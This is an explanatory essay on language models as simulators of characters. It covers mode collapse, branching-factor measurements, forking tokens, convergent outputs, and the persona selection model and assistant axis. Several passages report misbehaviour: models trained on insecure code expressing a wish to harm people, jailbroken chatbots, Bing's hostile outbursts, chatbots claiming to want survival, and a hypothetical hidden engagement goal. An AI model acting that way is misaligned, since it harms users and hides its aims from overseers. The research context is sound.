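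Real models have a milder version of this problem. Jan K had OpenAI's small model ada simulate coin flips by allowing it only the tokens "0" and "1". After producing the same token four or five times in a row, the model tended to keep repeating it. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row about once in a million tries. If a model starts fairly but repeats heads with probability 0.99 after five in a row, it will give 20 heads in a row about once in 37 tries.

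Far branches are less trustworthy than near ones. Training checks each prediction against human text, but the model writes nearly all of the text in a long branch, and small oddities make further oddities more likely. This problem would disappear only for a perfect predictor, which would generate text with exactly the same frequencies as human writing. With real models, a Loom user who prunes and edits also keeps the text close to the kind the model can predict.

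It is also unclear when a model can be said to simulate a mixture of characters. One simulator theorist wrote the model's output as a weighted sum over simulacra, much like the mentor formula, but was unsure whether a given model has this structure and whether having it would justify the word "simulate". A commenter asked what the sum meant beyond a way of dividing up probabilities. This is a fair concern because the division isn't unique. The mentor's 0.25 chance of locking the door came from 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, but 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 gives the same figure. One could even call the whole model a single simulacrum with a weight of 1. A list of characters is informative only if it stays short and correctly predicts how the text will develop over many steps.

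### Characters that are not yet settled

Murray Shanahan joined McDonell and Reynolds, who had written the 2021 paper, to bring these ideas to a scientific audience. "Role-Play with Large Language Models", which they published in Nature in 2023, describes a chatbot as a superposition of simulacra. The twenty-questions example comes from this paper. Janus regarded the paper as a restatement of *Simulators* and was surprised that Nature accepted it.

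Loom makes it easy to test whether a chatbot chose its object at the start of the game. A player reaches the end, asks the chatbot to reveal the object, then goes back one step and asks again. A person who has thought of a teapot will say "teapot" every time. If a chatbot gives probabilities of 0.5 to teapot, 0.3 to kettle and 0.2 to vase, two runs will agree only 38% of the time. But agreement doesn't prove that the chatbot chose early, since the answers may have left only one likely object. A stricter test branches right after the chatbot says it has thought of something. The player asks about a different object in each set of branches, such as "Is it a teapot?" or "Is it a kettle?", until every possible object is covered. If each run starts with a settled object and the answers are truthful, the frequencies of "yes" across the sets must add up to 1.

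Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds apply the same idea to false statements. An answer that a chatbot has made up will tend to vary between runs, while an outdated fact from its training data will keep appearing. In their view, a chatbot that says it wants to survive is playing a character, often one familiar from science fiction. They warn that it could still do real harm while playing the part if it had access to email or a bank account.

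Grgur Kovač and colleagues tested the idea of superposition with psychological questionnaires in "Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives" (2023). They gave models standard questions about personal values, cultural values and personality, and varied the text before them. The answers shifted when this text implied a set of values, and also when it had no obvious connection with values. A single questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of a model's "personality". The results support the claim that models express different values in different contexts, but they don't show whether a model is a mixture of characters or one system whose answers are easily swayed by context.

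A popular cartoon shows the language model behind the characters as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum inferred that users can never learn whether the shoggoth is suffering, since they only ever talk to the mask. Another user, violet hour, replied that this misreads janus, who had wanted a word for role-play without "the implication that someone is behind the mask". On violet hour's view, any moral concern might be owed to the character. A model that consistently behaves as one assistant, and then learns that it has violated that assistant's standards, would meet a condition that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard links to pain.

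In March 2023, Cleo Nardo used this way of thinking to propose the "Waluigi effect" on LessWrong, named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo argued that training a chatbot to be, say, honest makes it easier to draw out a dishonest one, because fiction is full of characters who turn out to be the opposite of what they seemed, and because describing a hero goes most of the way to describing his opposite. Nardo also argued that the chatbot can switch from honest to dishonest but not back, because a liar can behave honestly, whereas a single clear lie rules out the honest character. Nardo therefore predicted that long conversations would tend to end with the chatbot playing the villain.

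The asymmetry is real, but it can't make a mixture that updates by Bayes' rule drift towards villains on average. Suppose the liar starts with a weight of 0.1 and has a 5% chance of revealing himself on each turn. Over 20 turns, the chance of a lie is 0.1 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 6.4%. In the other 93.6% of conversations, the good behaviour lowers the liar's weight to about 3.8%. The liar's average weight across all the branches is still 0.1, and he reveals himself in at most one branch in ten, however long the conversation lasts.

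Real chatbots are not exact mixtures, and ada's coin flips show that generated text can drift, so the effect could still exist. Nardo relied on theory and on anecdotes, such as users tricking chatbots into breaking their rules and the hostile outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. These cases show that a polite character can give way to a rude one, but showing a one-way effect would require running many long conversations and counting the changes in both directions.

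## Chat training: fewer branches and a default character, 2022–2026

The 2021 essay and "Simulators" both describe base models. Chat assistants have also gone through post-training, which moves probability towards the answers a developer prefers and towards one character, the assistant.

### How post-training reshapes the tree

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model to predict sample conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. In the next stage, preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict people's ratings, and the developer uses its predictions as the reward for training the first.

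RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If an answer y has reward r(y) and the penalty has strength β, the ideal result is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.1 to answering a question helpfully and 0.9 to everything else, such as adding more questions to a list. Helpful answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The probability of a helpful answer rises to 0.86 with β = 0.25 and to 0.9996 with β = 0.1. Like Bayes' rule, the formula multiplies each old probability by a factor, so mild training resembles giving the model more evidence about who is speaking. If the penalty is weak, nearly all the probability goes to the branches with the highest reward.

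### "Are bugs real?"

In November 2022 janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which compared davinci, the original GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. davinci gave a wide range of replies to the question "Are bugs real?" The tuned model nearly always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%.

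The same contrast appeared when the models were asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Text-davinci-002 remained biased when the prompt attributed the number to a fair die. But when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, its distribution was more even than davinci's, so the training had not removed the variety in every context.

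Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, did not bring the variety back. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text broke down into nonsense. Janus also edited the answer about bugs partway through and let the model continue. The new text usually fit the edit and then returned to the same conclusion, once word for word. Janus called such endings attractors. In a Loom tree, they would appear as many branches with different middles and nearly the same ending.

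This was a serious loss for someone who used models to explore fiction. The tuned model gave almost no probability to most sensible continuations, and janus concluded that it was "not an engine for rendering consistent worlds anymore". But janus had chosen the examples by hand and noted that some prompts still produced varied answers.

Janus originally blamed RLHF for mode collapse in the post's title. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, added a correction and apologised for spreading the mistake. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a slightly different method. Janus's observations stand, but they don't show what caused the collapse. A March 2023 LessWrong post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, disputed that RLHF played a special role.

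The former housemate who wrote the preface to janus's collected posts says that chat training "foiled some of Janus's old frameworks" because developers now rewarded a stable personality as well as good prediction. According to the preface, janus had to start again on understanding these systems, and has since worked mostly on the personalities and welfare of chat models. The housemate still considers the early work useful, since every chatbot starts as a base model and gets most of its knowledge at that stage.

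### Counting the branches

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how far the tree narrows. Their branching factor is the exponential of the entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. For one step, where token i has probability pᵢ, it is

B = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally likely tokens give B = 4. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.168 and B is about 1.2, although four tokens are still possible. For a longer text, Yang and colleagues average the entropy over all steps before taking the exponential. There are then about B^N effective continuations of N tokens.

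Researchers drew 50 samples per prompt from base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Post-training typically divided the branching factor, the effective number of options for each next token, by two to five. At the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Halving the branching factor over 20 tokens reduces the number of effective continuations by a factor of about a million.

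Some of the narrowing occurs without post-training. The branching factor tended to fall as base models wrote more text, even after a prompt of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. The gap between base and chat models also depends on the settings. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a branching factor of 1.31 before post-training and 1.28 after.

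OLMo 2 is an open family of models with published intermediate versions, so researchers can measure the effect of each training stage. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a separate series of models, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Two kinds of preference training, one of them the standard RLHF algorithm, then each brought it to 2.17. These results agree with janus's correction, because a model can lose much of its variety before any RLHF begins.

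Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", for which the base model already had a narrow set of continuations. To test this, they had the large Llama 3 base model write, with a small chat model supplying one word whenever the base model was uncertain. The branching factor dropped, and most of the supplied words came early. In the 2021 essay's terms, an opening like "Sure" removes much of the interpretational multiplicity, because it rules out the exam papers, forum threads and novels in which the same question might have appeared. The test is suggestive, but the chat model chose the word at every uncertain point, so it may have contributed more than style.

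Yang and colleagues also advise users to branch early. They resampled a reasoning model's answers from the 25th and the 200th token, and accuracy fell sharply. A new ending drawn from the same probabilities as the old one should be equally accurate on average, so the fall probably reflects how they selected, sampled or scored the answers. Branching early is still good advice for anyone who wants variety, because more of the text can still change.

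### Single tokens that decide the answer

A narrow tree can still contain important forks. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues searched for them in an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5. They generated one answer to a question and went through it token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5%, they substituted it and sampled 30 continuations. They then used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to look for places where the mix of answers suddenly changed.

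One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and nearly all the probability shifted to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in a different year. In a mathematics problem, the most common final answer was either $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

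Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers on a general knowledge test, 27% on school mathematics and none on a simple coin-flip task. Analysing each answer took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions per task. Only 7% of stories had such a change, but the prompt had required one of two given endings, so this figure is weak evidence about fiction written without that constraint.

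These forks work like the locked door in the mentor example. They are also compatible with janus's attractors, because many edits leave the ending unchanged even though a few tokens can lead to a different one. Bigelow and colleagues point out that a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" will usually correct the slip, whereas a language model may go on to tell a story about a hole.

### Time is a river

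Different models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity by converting the answers to vectors and comparing their directions, with 1 meaning the same direction. Among the 25 models reported in detail, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output may be the cause, but they could not check this because companies keep their training details private.

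In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that Jiang and colleagues had used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs behind the original scores did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

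The river metaphor also persisted, appearing in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. Among the 617 answers based on a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors, again the exponential of the entropy, was only 1.86. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and many people might also choose a river.

The ratings may be one cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to prefer familiar text, even apart from its quality. If this preference adds α ln P_old(y) to the reward, the formula above raises every old probability to the power 1 + α/β. With a power of 3, four answers at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01, and the effective number of answers falls from 3.6 to 2.4, even if no rater thinks the most common answer is the best.

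Their remedy is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user then draws one joke from the list. A single branch now contains several alternatives, so the variety no longer depends on separate runs.

The probabilities may add little, though, and most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o to simple questions, the original verbalized prompt covered 77.6% of the possible answers and the plain request covered 92.8%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89.3% and 92.4%.

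Mode collapse remained a problem in late 2026. *PRISM* (2026) notes that it also slows reinforcement learning, because a model that repeats one solution gives the training process few alternatives to reward.

### The assistant as a character

An assistant's replies depend on the character it is supposed to play. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argued in the essay *the void* (2025) that developers had left that character largely undefined. When they first had base models play a helpful AI assistant, the training text contained no real examples of one. The developers supplied some sample dialogues and a few desired traits, and the network had to fill in the rest. Later models also learned from what people wrote about earlier chatbots, so their character came partly from those descriptions. The essay draws on the history of chatbots and a close reading of their behaviour,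 and it does not measure how much each source contributed.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) drew predictions from a similar idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns many characters from human text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

The mentor calculation works here too. Suppose the Assistant has a 0.98 probability of being well-meaning and 0.02 of being malicious, and that these characters would slip a security flaw into someone's code with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. After one example of such code, the malicious character's weight is 0.01 / (0.0098 + 0.01), or about 0.51. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters might well supply it and the weights would hardly change. (These figures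 are invented.)

Researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Another team found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled this change. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that the training had strengthened an existing type of character.

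Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They prompted each model to play 275 roles and averaged its internal activity for each one. In all three models, the main direction of variation had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant was near the consultants. When they shifted the activity away from that end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, sometimes with an invented birthplace.

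The direction seems to exist before post-training. The base version of Gemma had almost the same direction, although this test used text that the chat version had written. In a stronger test, researchers pushed two base models towards the assistant end while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to", and the models more often wrote as therapists and consultants. These results provide the evidence from inside the model that earlier talk of superposed characters lacked, but they show a scale on which characters differ rather than a weighted list of characters.

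Post-training keeps a model only loosely near the assistant end of the axis. In conversations with a simulated user, the models stayed there while helping with code but moved away during emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well, but not how far the model had moved since its previous reply, so the drift depended more on what the user had just written than on the model's earlier position. Lu and colleagues then kept the models' activity along the axis from falling below a set level. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous role, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

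### Goals without a character

Reward training could also create goals or habits that belonged to the process writing the text rather than to any character in it. *Mysteries of mode collapse* recounts an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that his team had trained too hard to produce positive text. The model steered every story it was given towards a wedding party. At least once it ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding, though no character in the first story had been planning one.

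Marks and colleagues describe a subtler possibility. If a company trained a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. Each character could be sincere, and none would need to care about engagement, so studying them one at a time would not reveal that goal.

They also report a 2026 experiment that is hard to explain if the Assistant's preferences affect only the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the user would ask a harmless question about dice, and tails meant the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. When continuing the user's message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. It showed the same preference on many of 50 similar prompts, while the base model usually stayed near even odds. The network itself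 may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other speakers the model writes. The model may also have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would like.

Other evidence suggests that much of the base model survives chat training. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" as if it were part of a computer file. In one comparison of base and chat models, under 1% of the internal features were new in the chat model, and these often concerned refusals or questions about the model's emotions. A small share of new features could still have large effects, so this result does not rule out new goals.

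The persona account explains well why narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. The coin experiment shows that post-training also changes text outside the Assistant's part. Marks and colleagues, who build Claude, did not notice their account becoming less useful as post-training grew in 2025, but this is only their impression. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken the account, since chess programs learn to pursue goals without human characters to imitate.

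### How much came from the 2021 essay

Bigelow and colleagues cite janus's 2021 post introducing Loom, alongside Borges, for the picture of text as a branching tree. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus extends the idea, using Loom's plots to show the tree narrowing. A LessWrong reviewer later credited that post with popularising the phrase "mode collapse" for language models.

Janus's ideas reached the work on personas mainly through the 2022 post "Simulators". Marks and colleagues cite it among several sources and do not claim the general idea as their own. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points readers to "Simulators", "the void" and the persona selection model.

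The branching factor resembles janus's multiverse but may not come from it. Yang and colleagues also describe sampling as a tree, but they cite research on search algorithms for the idea. Ari Holtzman worked on both their paper and the one about forking tokens, so he had probably come across janus's version, but that does not show that the measure was based on it.
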